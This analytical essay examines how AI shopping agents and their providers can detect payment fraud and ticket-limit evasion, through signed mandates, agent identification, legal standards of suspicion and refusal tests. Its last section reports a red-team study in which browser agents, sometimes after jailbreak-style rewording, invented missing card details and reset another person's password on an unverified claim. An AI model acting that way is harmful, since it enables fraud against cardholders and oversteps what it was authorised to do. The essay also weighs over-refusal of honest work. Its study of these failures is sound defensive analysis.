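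1. Before any shopping, the agent provider passes a card network's certification and creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and registers the public key in a directory. Only the private key can produce the agent's signature, but anyone can use the public key to check it.
2. The user logs in to the agent's platform and authorises it to buy things for her. The platform asks the card network for a payment token, which may work only once, only at one shop or only for a limited time.
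3. She approves the limits of the errand on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved. This creates an "open" mandate, which includes the agent's public key so that another agent cannot use it.
4. The agent visits the shop and signs each request. The shop looks up the public key and checks the signature, along with a timestamp and a one-time number that stop a criminal from copying the request and sending it again. Mastercard tells shops to reject any signature valid for more than eight minutes.
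5. The shop sends back a signed offer of one pair for $129. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the offer, which is a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the price, the hash no longer matches.
6. The company that supplies the payment credential compares the payment with the user's limits and releases the credential. The shop makes the same comparison for the order, then takes the money. Each side issues a receipt.

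If the user is present, she approves the final order and doesn't need an open mandate. In both cases, AP2 requires ordinary code to do the checking, because it treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore protects the user well against an agent that misbehaves or falls for a prompt injection, but it was not designed to protect anyone from the user.

### What the checks prove

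| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's signature | The request came from a registered agent and nobody altered it | Which person is using the agent |
| Payment token | The network issued a credential linked to a particular card | Whether the user obtained the card lawfully |
| Mandate | Somebody approved these goods and these limits | Whether that person's purpose is honest |

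In the card example, a thief who adds a stolen card to an agent can pass every check in this table, because the agent is genuine and the thief will approve the purchase. The thief therefore has to be stopped when adding the card. If the bank texts a code to the cardholder at that point, a thief who has only the card number can't add it. The student can add the card if their mother reads out the code, which is also fairly good evidence that she agreed. But fraudsters do trick people into reading out such codes.

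The ticket example is harder. Shops can verify signed requests from ChatGPT's agent with OpenAI's public key, but the signature identifies ChatGPT rather than the person using it. A shop that receives ten orders with the same signature can't infer that they came from one reseller, because thousands of unrelated fans may be using ChatGPT. Fintech News Singapore reports that shops can also use Visa's protocol to check whether a customer has an account with them, but the reseller has ten accounts, so all ten orders would pass.

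A signature may help a dishonest user. Mastercard's guide recommends giving requests with a valid signature the highest level of trust, while unknown software gets the shop's usual treatment for bots. Someone who uses a script to test stolen card numbers would therefore be trusted more after switching to a certified agent. Mastercard anticipates part of this problem and tells shops to keep their normal fraud checks.

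Mandates are more useful after something has gone wrong. If the user denies ordering the headphones, the mandates and receipts show what she approved and what the shop agreed to sell. But AP2 lets a shop accept a mandate based on either the user's own credential or a list of trusted agent providers. A shop that uses the list relies on the provider to know its user, so the evidence is only as reliable as the provider's identity check.

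### Identity checks by AI companies

Providers that join the card networks' programmes already accept a private version of the duty to identify customers. To pass certification with Mastercard, Visa or American Express, an agent must confirm the consumer's identity and obtain explicit authorisation before it buys anything. Mastercard's guide covers the identity check in a single line, which is broad enough that either a password or a passport could satisfy it.

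Authenticating a user, for example with a password, shows that she is probably the person who opened the account. Identifying her means establishing who that person is, which banks do with documents or databases. A thief who opens an account under an invented name can therefore pass every password check without being identified.

A provider could rely on the card-issuing bank's identity checks instead of collecting identity documents itself. The bank has already identified the cardholder, so when it confirms that the cardholder added the card to the agent, the provider can link the agent to a verified person. This adds very little work for honest users. It doesn't cover users who never add a card, but they also have less opportunity to commit payment fraud through the agent.

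Stricter checks by providers would have limited effect as long as shops accept agents that have no provider. People can run open-source agents such as OpenClaw on their own machines, and these carry no card-network credentials. Writing for Mastercard, Fourez (October 2025) said in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that shops could admit approved agents "while blocking untrusted traffic". But in a later guide, Mastercard tells shops not to block an agent merely because it is unregistered, and to use the same safeguards as for any online card payment, such as asking the bank to verify the cardholder.

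This is fair to honest hobbyists, but it also lets a thief go elsewhere when a provider asks for a passport. The bank's check would still apply there, which suggests that it is more useful against card fraud than a second identity check by the provider.

### Know your agent in 2026

According to Gordon, the International Monetary Fund observed in an April note that an agent may respond differently to the same prompt, whereas payment systems depend on predictable rules and clear accountability. Signed mandates partly address this mismatch by having ordinary code check whatever the agent decides to buy.

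The systems also have to recognise one another's agents. On September 6, Ant International announced that it was working with Visa and Mastercard on a common framework so that other networks, digital wallets and marketplaces could recognise an agent approved by one network. They are using BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Later that month, six major banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*).

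Two pilots reported in November tested KYA in business payments. In one, Visa and two payment software companies, BILL and Billtrust, let agents pay invoices that the buyer had already approved. In the other, an agent for the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed a euro balance at J.P. Morgan and could request currency trades. The bank's agent checked each request against a signed mandate, then could carry it out, refuse it or pass it to a person.

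Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, considers these pilots far from a world in which agents choose suppliers and negotiate terms by themselves. The pilots are also an easy test of identification, because the companies involved already had business relationships, which a shop dealing with a stranger's agent does not have.

The pilots may do more to reduce false positives than to catch criminals. Lev Brodsky of FinteqHub, a payments company, told Daly that older fraud software flags a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server as suspicious, though it is routine for an agent. A valid signature could stop a bank from declining an honest customer's order for that reason.

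Much of the enthusiasm for KYA comes from companies that sell it or would profit from it. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) relies heavily on an article by Johnny Ayers, the chief executive of Socure, which sells identity checks. Ayers argues that without KYA, nobody could tell a legitimate shopping agent from a malicious bot impersonating one. Visa and Mastercard run the programmes that agents would have to join, and Ant sells payment services.

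These companies are good sources on how the technology works, but their forecasts of fraud without it deserve more caution. NIST, the US standards agency, is more neutral and began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February.

### Does an agent have to declare itself?

Certification helps a shop recognise an agent only if the agent's provider wants the shop to recognise it. Perplexity did not want Amazon to recognise the optional assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop for the user. Before the release, Amazon had said that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the dispute by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

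Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. On March 9, 2026, a district court in California ordered Perplexity to stop the disputed access while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

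The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that the assistant is a tool, so the word "whoever" cannot refer to it. Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers either. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The user was therefore the one who accessed the store. The digital-rights group EFF had made a similar argument to the court.

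This reasoning may not protect every provider. Some agents browse from the provider's cloud computers, so the provider's own machines contact the shop, and Ropes & Gray warns that this design could lead to a different result. The judges also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

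Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. In the latest ruling, on September 10, the court left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that Amazon says evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the statement concerned how the assistant works, the alleged error could matter a good deal, since the August ruling depended on those technical facts.

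The courts have not created a general duty for agents to identify themselves, though a shop can try to impose one by contract, as Amazon is also doing with Meta's Muse. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's complaint that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

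Websites detect undeclared agents very unevenly, because user-agent strings are easy to fake, internet addresses change, and puzzles meant to stop bots also stop legitimate agents.

Requiring agents to declare themselves would help shops apply their own fraud checks, but it would also make it easier for a dominant shop to shut out competitors' agents. Perplexity had an obvious reason to keep its agent hidden, since Amazon had already told it to keep out. A legislature could require agents to declare themselves but let large shops refuse them only for specific reasons, such as repeated fraud. Even then, the shop would learn that the agent came from Perplexity or Meta, but nothing more about the user.

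Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a case that Ticketmaster won against RMG in 2007. He understands that RMG supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and helped them use it. If the user is the one who acts, he asks, should Ticketmaster have sued only the brokers? He thinks courts may look more closely at how much a software company does for its users, and that at some undefined point the company becomes responsible. That could matter for an agent provider that runs the browser, enters the names and places the orders, because it does much of the work for the user.

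### Registering agents as "A-corps"

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose making identification compulsory for agents and for the businesses that deal with them. They distinguish between "thin" identity, which ties an agent's actions to a responsible human, and "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another so that the law can give each its own incentives. They compare thin identity to KYC rules. Thin identity is enough for dealing with fraud by the user, because an agent that buys a laptop for a thief is pursuing the thief's goal.

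Their solution to both problems is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that AI agents would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would record its owners and its public keys. To act for the A-corp, an agent would present a digital credential, which could carry limits such as a $100 spending cap. The shop would check the credential against the registry in a fraction of a second, and an order above the limit would fail.

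Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with and accident victims cannot choose an agent with good credentials. They would eventually require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to verify them. A business that failed to verify an agent might share liability for the harm. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

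The shop would not normally learn the owner's name. As with a credit card, it would know that the credential was valid, and investigators could later find out who owned it. In the card example, this would improve on current KYA systems, where a valid signature can be traced only to the agent provider.

The article discusses several objections, including that A-corps treat software too much like people and could help AI systems accumulate power. Fraud is another problem. A thief could pay someone else to register as the owner, as criminals already do with shell companies. The registry would then list a real person, but not the true owner. Preventing this would require checks on owners at least as good as a bank's, but the United States recently exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to FinCEN.

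Limited liability is another concern. An A-corp holding $200 could buy $1,500 of goods with a stolen card, and the victim could not recover most of the loss from it. Arbel and colleagues reply that owners who direct wrongdoing would remain personally liable, as they are in ordinary companies. But this helps only if the police can find the owner, which again depends on the registry having the right name.

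The proposal also seems out of proportion to most shopping. Its defenders say it places no new burden on people who act for themselves, since they would not need an A-corp to buy headphones in person or on a website, but a blind user who relies on an agent because shops' websites are hard to use would have to own a registered company to buy the same headphones. Providers could make registration nearly automatic, or hold one A-corp for all their users. But a shared A-corp's credential would identify only the provider, so the shop still would not know which user was behind the agent.

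The traceable credential is the part of the proposal that is useful against consumer fraud, and it does not require a new kind of company. The lighter version would be easier to justify for agents that manage large sums with little supervision.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

With a credential that allows selective disclosure, people can identify themselves without handing over a passport. A customer buying alcohol, for example, can prove that she is old enough without revealing her name or date of birth, which the shop doesn't need.

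AP2 uses a format of this kind for its mandates. Suppose a bank issues a credential containing a customer's name, address and the statement "over 18". For each item, the bank adds a long random number, called a salt, and calculates a hash:

hash = H(salt, label, value)

The bank signs the list of hashes and gives the customer the credential along with the salts and the original values. To prove she is over 18, she gives the shop only the salt and value for that entry. The shop recalculates the hash, finds it in the list, and checks the bank's signature. It also sees the hashes for her name and address, but can't recover the original values from them. If the hashes were unsalted, the shop could guess common names, hash each one and look for a match.

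In AP2, a shop sees only the limits that apply to its order. Suppose the user tells the agent to buy either headphones for under $150 or a speaker for under $100. If the agent chooses the headphones, it shows the shop only the limits for the headphones. Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent, released in March 2026, links the consumer's verified identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase. It also gives each company only the information it needs.

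This method hides the contents of a credential, but if she shows the same signed list to two shops, they can compare the lists and discover that they have the same customer. She can avoid this by getting a batch of credentials and using a new one each time. Zero-knowledge proofs, a more advanced method, let her prove that she holds a valid credential without showing the signature.

A ticket seller would want some of that linking. A credential could give each person a single, permanent pseudonym at each shop, different from the ones they use at other shops. Ticketmaster could then see that ten accounts belonged to one buyer without learning who the buyer was or being able to match the pseudonym with one used elsewhere. The family of six would have six pseudonyms and could buy their tickets. A reseller who wanted more pseudonyms would have to borrow or buy other people's credentials. That is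 harder than inventing names, although the brokers in the FTC's cases allegedly got accounts from friends and strangers.

To detect stolen cards, an agent provider needs to know whether the user is the cardholder or has the cardholder's permission. The issuing bank is best placed to certify this, and a parent could ask it to add a child as an authorised user. The bank would send the provider only a yes or no, so the provider would hold no identity documents that hackers could steal.

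If the purchase turns out to be fraudulent anyway, investigators will need someone who can connect the credential to a person. A legislature would have to decide who keeps the record linking them and when a court can order its release. Leaving that record with the bank would give agent providers the least new information about their users.

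## What an agent can infer from a suspicious instruction

If the issuing bank confirmed that a user may use a card, the agent provider would have little need to guess. Without that confirmation, the agent has to rely on the user's words and whatever else it encounters during the task. Its response to a suspicious request should depend on how strong the suspicion is, and the law already distinguishes several grades of suspicion.

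### Grades of awareness

Actual knowledge is the highest grade. A user who writes "I bought this card number online, so order before the owner notices" has admitted the theft. The user might be joking, but an agent does little harm by treating the admission as true.

Wilful blindness comes close to knowledge. The leading American definition comes from a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, copied a rival's deep fryer that it had bought in Hong Kong. The fryer had no US patent markings because it was made for sale outside the United States. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to look for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a company is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. Indifference to a known risk is not enough.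 An agent provider that rarely reads its logs would therefore probably not be wilfully blind, but one whose staff think an account is testing stolen cards and switch off the alerts to avoid finding out probably would be.

Suspicion requires less. In *Jacob Gross v R* (2024), an English money-laundering case, the Court of Appeal adopted the description of suspicion from *R v Da Silva* (2006) as thinking that there is a "more than fanciful" possibility. A vague feeling of unease does not count, but the suspicion need not have reasonable grounds. The defence in *Da Silva* argued that Parliament could not have meant to convict people whose suspicions were groundless. The court called this "an impossible argument", according to Crimeline (2014), a criminal-law website.

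The American rule for banks adds "reason to suspect", which depends on the facts the bank had, not on what its staff concluded from them. Some commenters on the proposed rule objected to this wording, but FinCEN kept it in its *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1996) to bring "a concept of due diligence" into reporting.

A red flag on its own is the lowest grade of suspicion and warrants only a closer look. The FFIEC, which coordinates US bank examiners, lists examples in *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"*.

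Knowledge, wilful blindness and suspicion all depend on what somebody believed, and it is hard to say what software believes or whether its belief counts as the provider's. "Reason to suspect" suits agents better, because a court can read the conversation and ask what a careful company would have concluded from it. But banks must also look for a reasonable explanation in the available facts, and an agent has few facts to examine. A single odd instruction is therefore usually just a red flag, though it may become reason to suspect if the user's answers don't explain it.

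### Who sees what

| Party | What it sees | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The instruction, the conversation and the web pages it visits | The card's history, and often the cardholder's name |
| Agent provider | The user's account and, if it keeps logs, other tasks and users | What the user does through other providers |
| Shop | The order, the delivery address, the device, and the results of the address and security-code checks | The instruction |
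| Card issuer | The cardholder's identity and spending history | The instruction, and usually the items bought |

The shop may also see less than it used to. *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that shops and payment companies now deal less with a person and more with an automated request. If the agent runs on the provider's cloud computer, the shop sees that computer instead of the customer's device.

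A shop usually checks a card by comparing addresses rather than names. The customer enters a billing address, and the shop's payment system sends it through the card network to the issuer. The issuer compares it with the address on file and returns a code within seconds. According to Verifi's *Chargebacks & Disputes FAQ*, the issuer typically compares only the house number and postcode, and the check covers cardholders in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

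The issuer can also check the three- or four-digit security code on the card. Chase's *AVS and card verification codes* advises shops to approve an order if both checks match and to review partial matches, which can result from a missing apartment number. It suggests automatic refusal only for expensive orders that fail both checks. Passing them shows that the customer knows certain details, but not that she has permission to use the card. A thief with a photograph of the card and the owner's address can pass both. A student with permission to use her mother's card may fail the address check if she types her college address.

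Shops can ask for a name check, but it is optional. Visa's *Account Name Inquiry* (2023) describes a service where the shop sends the cardholder's name and card number without charging the card, and an algorithm compares the names. Adyen's *Name validation* adds that the check depends on the issuer being ready for it, and that Adyen supports it only for Visa and Mastercard payments in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe. Many purchases probably go through without anyone comparing names.

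An agent that pays with a token may never see a name. AP2 and Stripe's Link wallet both keep card details from the shopping agent. Link can give the agent a shared payment token instead, as Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay*.

The shop can learn more from this token than the agent does. The sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* includes a billing name. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the shop can see the card's brand and last four digits, and may receive scores for the likelihood that the card is stolen or that someone is testing it. But the token does not pass on the result of any earlier security-code check. Many agents therefore could not follow a law that told them to refuse cards with mismatched names, although a wallet or shop might be able to.

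The issuer may learn that an agent was involved. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol AP2* describes a signal that also shows the issuer whether the user was present, without revealing the cart's contents. It is unclear how many issuers receive this signal. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026.

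### The card example

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a $1,500 laptop, and the agent can see that the name on the card is not the user's. The mismatch is a weak red flag, because families share cards, employees use company cards, and people change their names. TabaPay's *Account Name Inquiry FAQ* notes that an issuer may hold several names for one account, including a maiden name and the names of secondary account holders. The agent should ask whether the cardholder has agreed to the purchase. For a $10 phone case on a card that the bank has already confirmed, it could proceed without asking.

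The user replies, "It's my mum's, and she said it's fine." That explanation is reasonable and nothing in the conversation contradicts it, so the agent should proceed. But it should leave the other safeguards in place by entering the mother's real billing address and letting her answer any request from the bank to confirm the payment.

The shop then asks for the security code, and the user doesn't have it. There may be an innocent reason, such as the card being in the mother's purse, but a mother who agreed to the purchase can read out the code. The agent should keep the laptop in the cart and not charge the card until the user has the code. It can also offer to use another card. A missing code means much less when the agent pays with a token, because the shop may never ask for a code.

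Some shops accept cards without the code, at greater risk to themselves, according to Oracle's *What's the difference between credit card payments made with a CVN*. If the user asks the agent to find one of those shops, or to guess the code, the agent should refuse to use the card. An honest student could more easily ring her mother, so trying to avoid the check with a borrowed card gives the provider reason to suspect fraud.

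Finally, the user pastes in a list of thirty card numbers and asks which of them work. The agent should refuse the whole task, and the provider should suspend payments on the account until someone has reviewed it. An office manager may well have thirty company cards, but she can ask the bank which are active rather than test each with a small purchase. Another claim of permission would not help, because thirty cardholders are very unlikely to have agreed to this.

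### The ticket example

A request for four concert tickets is ordinary, and the agent should proceed if the seller allows four. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user telling an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent does not need to ask whether the user plans to resell them, since resale is lawful in many places. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* warns that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. An agent that refused resellers out of sympathy for fans would come close to doing that.

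The user then asks the agent to buy four tickets through each of three accounts. FFIEC's list includes a similar red flag for banks, a customer with accounts in various names that lack a business purpose or seem to hide the real owner. The agent should read the seller's posted limit and ask whose accounts they are. If the limit is per customer and the accounts belong to three adults in one family who all want to go, the agent can buy up to the limit for each. If the limit is per household, the agent should buy four tickets in total. It could also ask each adult to approve their own order, which takes a family a minute or two but is tedious for a reseller with fifty invented customers.

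If the user adds, "Use different browsers and addresses so they can't tell the accounts are all mine", the agent should refuse. The user has now stated the purpose, so the agent doesn't have to infer it. A family has little reason to hide that its members live together. The BOTS Act bans this kind of evasion for many American events. Evading the limit on limited-edition trainers may be lawful, but the agent could still refuse if its provider has a policy against deceiving shops.

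Technical limits can help, but they have gaps. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent from presenting a second open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the previous one. This stops the agent from turning one approval into ten orders, but a reseller can sign ten approvals. Hogan Lovells recommends that shops limit transactions per device, payment card and agent provider, as well as per account. A limit per card would catch careless resellers. A limit per provider would treat everyone who uses ChatGPT as one customer, so it makes sense mainly as an emergency measure.

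### Permission that the agent cannot verify

Any user can claim to have permission, and thieves will soon learn which wording works. An agent should therefore rely on such a claim only when the request was ambiguous to begin with, such as a purchase on one relative's card. The claim should not lead the agent to do something it would otherwise refuse, such as guessing a security code.

Banks face the same problem with customers' explanations. When FinCEN issued its 1996 rule, it wrote that a bank should file a report if it determines that a customer has given false information. An agent can at least compare a user's claim with the rest of the conversation. If a user says a card is her mother's after saying she found it on a train, the agent has good reason to stop.

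When the conversation contains no clues, the agent can refer the question to someone who can answer it. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the issuer, the shop or another party can challenge a payment, and the user can respond in a banking app. If a daughter says her mother agreed to a payment and the bank sends the challenge to the mother's phone, the mother's approval is much better evidence than the daughter's word. This works badly for a carer who shops for someone unable to use a phone, so banks would also need a way to register the carer's permission in advance.

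Timing also matters, because an agent cannot question a user who is unavailable. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy, from agents that only advise to agents that manage money with no human oversight of individual transactions. The more autonomous the agent, the more it should ask at the start. AP2 also lets a shop bring the user back into the transaction if the shop is unsure what they wanted.

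### Schemes split into innocent parts

A careful thief can avoid most of these questions by splitting the work across separate conversations. On Monday the thief asks which electronics shops accept cards without a security code. On Tuesday they ask the agent to find a parcel locker near a railway station. On Wednesday they order a laptop, and a week later another with a different card. Each request has an innocent explanation, and an agent without access to earlier conversations has no reason to connect them.

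FinCEN wrote in 1996 that a skilful money launderer often splits transfers among several financial institutions so that none of them has the complete picture. In the *Gross* case, a businessman with a car-repair company processed card payments for medicines that others were selling unlawfully. He denied knowing or suspecting that the money was criminal, but he said he had set up several merchant accounts to avoid triggering the algorithms that flag possible money laundering.

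Banking law partly addresses the problem of scattered evidence through its reporting rule, which allows a bank to share the underlying facts with another financial institution to prepare a joint report (eCFR). Agent providers have no such channel, so if a thief uses one provider for research and another for shopping, the theft may be noticed only by the card issuer, which sees the charges, or by the shop, which sees several orders going to the same locker.

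It would be unreasonable to blame a model for missing a pattern it was never shown. The provider could do more without reading every conversation, by counting how many cards each user tries, how many shop accounts they use and how many of their payments fail. Stripe's sample token includes a card "fingerprint", a code for recognising the same card again without storing its number. If providers received similar codes from their payment companies, they could notice a user trying thirty cards, even across thirty separate sessions.

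### Acts that an agent can refuse on sight

An agent can refuse an act without further information when no likely fact outside the conversation would make it acceptable and honest people have another way to get what they need. Testing a list of live cards and guessing security codes both meet these conditions. But whether it is acceptable to use a relative's card, send a laptop to a new address or buy through several accounts depends on facts that the bank or the provider may have, such as whether the cardholder agreed or how many other cards the user tried last week.

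Lawful security testing is the hardest case for this approach. A shop may hire someone to find out whether its checkout blocks card testing, and the tester's request may look just like a thief's. But the tester does not need strangers' live cards, because payment companies offer test modes with dummy numbers. Stripe's sample token ends in 4242 and has "livemode" turned off. An agent can therefore run thirty dummy cards through a test checkout and still refuse to try thirty real ones on a live site.

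A tester who wants to know whether a ticket site's purchase limits work may have to use the live site. That test is legitimate only with the site's permission, which the agent cannot confirm from a chat message. The agent's provider can confirm it by checking the testing firm's contract with the ticket site, and could then allow the test on that firm's account and on that site only.

### Ordinary lives that look irregular

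Many honest people would match several entries on a bank's list of red flags. FFIEC's examples include a disconnected phone, no employment record, business use of a personal account, and several people sharing an address. These could describe someone who has just moved, a carer, a freelancer or a large family. A carer who shops for three housebound neighbours might use three cards in three names in one afternoon. The agent should ask her about the cards, and she could easily explain them. Blocking every user at the third card would stop her, but a limit of ten would let her continue and still catch the thief with thirty.

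FinCEN's first draft of the 1996 rule would have made banks report transactions that were unusual for a customer's "class of customer". The agency deleted that phrase after critics warned that banks would compare groups of people by their personal characteristics. Under the final rule, banks consider what is normal for the particular customer.

An agent that knows nothing about a user's past cannot compare the user's behavior with it, so it may instead judge the user by how similar people seem to behave, a comparison FinCEN rejected. Copying the banks' red-flag lists into the agent's instructions could make this worse. One of FFIEC's red flags for terrorist financing is money from a business whose owners share the same origin, which could describe almost any family shop. Agents should respond to what the user does, such as trying many cards, dodging a check or giving contradictory answers,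 and should not count a foreign name or poor spelling against anyone.

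## How well deployed agents and their providers stop fraud

In October 2025 hCaptcha, a company that sells bot detection to websites, asked five agents to carry out abusive tasks, including card testing. According to its *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025), the agents completed 81 of the 89 cases it counted. An agent that asked about one borrowed card and refused to try thirty would have been a clear improvement on those available at the time.

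AI developers have since published better results from their own tests, and Anthropic has described criminals it caught using its models. Few of the tests directly cover payment fraud, so much of the evidence must come from similar kinds of misuse.

### The hCaptcha test

hCaptcha chose 20 common kinds of abuse, ranging from running multiple accounts to impersonating a customer. The testers first made each request in plain English. If an agent refused, they reworded the request slightly, and if it still refused they tried a very basic jailbreak. hCaptcha left out cases that did not apply to a particular agent.

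| Agent | Cases | Completed | Refused | Gave in after one or more retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Manus | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 2 | 5 |

Two of the findings bear on the card example. Atlas, Gemini and Comet invented missing card details, although an agent should stop when a user cannot supply the security code. Atlas also reset the password on someone else's account after the tester claimed to have approval, which Atlas could not verify. Such a reset could lock the real owner out.

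hCaptcha has a commercial reason to make agents look dangerous, and its report ends by promoting its own product. Its figures also don't quite add up. Claude Computer Use, for example, has 18 completions in 18 cases, plus three cases in which a missing feature stopped it. There were 16 such cases across the five agents. Even if hCaptcha wrongly counted all of them as completions, the agents would still have finished 65 of 89 cases, or 73%.

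The test also included no honest requests, so an agent that refused everything would have earned a perfect score. An agent may complete a task without stealing anything, for example if it enters a stolen card number on a checkout page and the bank declines the payment. hCaptcha gives no separate result for card testing and does not estimate how much money a criminal could have made.

Missing features hindered the agents 16 times, while only two refusals held. Developers keep adding features, so this accidental protection will shrink and refusals will need to replace it. hCaptcha also points out that most of these tools send every request through the provider's server. Those providers could therefore have blocked a card-testing task even when the model did not refuse it.

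### Developers' tests

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It includes two tests of agents that receive harmful instructions from their users.

In one test, the agent could operate a computer in a closed environment and received 112 malicious tasks. They covered surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and "scaled abuse". The other test used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This test included 61 malicious requests, such as help with malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each of these requests ten times.

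| Model | Refused malicious computer tasks | Refused malicious coding requests | Helped with permitted coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.71% | 90.3% | 98.4% |

These results are much better than hCaptcha's, but the tasks were different, so the gap does not measure progress. Mythos 5.1 still failed to refuse 16 of the 112 malicious computer tasks. Opus 5 did best on that test and worst on the coding one, so a regulator could not use a single refusal rate to certify a model as safe. Fraud is not one of the three categories in the computer test. "Scaled abuse" may include some of it, but the results don't show how often any of these models would agree to test stolen cards.

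Newer models are not always stricter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

Operating a computer may weaken a model's refusals. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 showed some kinds of misuse on a graphical screen that were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". Anthropic concluded that its standard training probably worked less well there. The newer results are consistent with this. Without extra instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful chat requests and refused 85.71% of the computer tasks. The requests and scoring differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to test shopping agents on checkout pages rather than rely on how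 the same model behaves in a chat.

### What the provider adds to the model

Anthropic ran the computer and coding tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, such as real-time checks and later investigation of suspicious activity. A deployed agent may therefore stop more misuse than the table shows.

In the chat test, one provider control greatly reduced failures. When Anthropic added the standing instructions it uses on its own website, Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, so failures fell from about one in 19 to one in 213. Refusals of acceptable requests rose only slightly, from zero to 0.34%.

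A company that builds its own shopping agent on Anthropic's model has to write its own instructions, which may be worse than Anthropic's. A duty that applied only to the model's developer would not account for this difference. It makes more sense to test the finished product, with the instructions and payment tools that customers will use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra acts more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when users ask an agent for help with harmful acts such as fraud. The evaluation scores the model's actions as well as its final answer, which matters because an agent could place a fraudulent order and then write a refusal.

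OpenAI built these tests from difficult examples in real use, including cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The comparison is therefore fair evidence that Astra improved on Sol, but it does not measure what share of real fraud attempts Astra would stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI both judge their models by their own policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company's usage policy lists prohibited uses and sets extra requirements for high-risk ones. OpenAI's main safety score depends on whether the model's response and actions break its policies. A provider can therefore improve its score by changing either its model or its policy. If the policy did not cover evading a shop's purchase limit, an agent could help a reseller get around the limit to buy fifty pairs of trainers and still pass.

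### Strictness and honest work

A model can refuse more criminal requests by becoming more cautious about all requests. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also more often refused requests that would not, on balance, cause harm.

The coding test gives a rough idea of the trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with permitted ones. Anthropic made 610 requests of each kind to each model. Compared with Opus 5, Sonnet 5 refused about 43 more of the malicious requests and failed to help with about 17 more of the permitted ones. Real users make far more honest requests than criminal ones, so outside the test, Sonnet 5 would fail to help with many more honest requests for each extra criminal one it refused.

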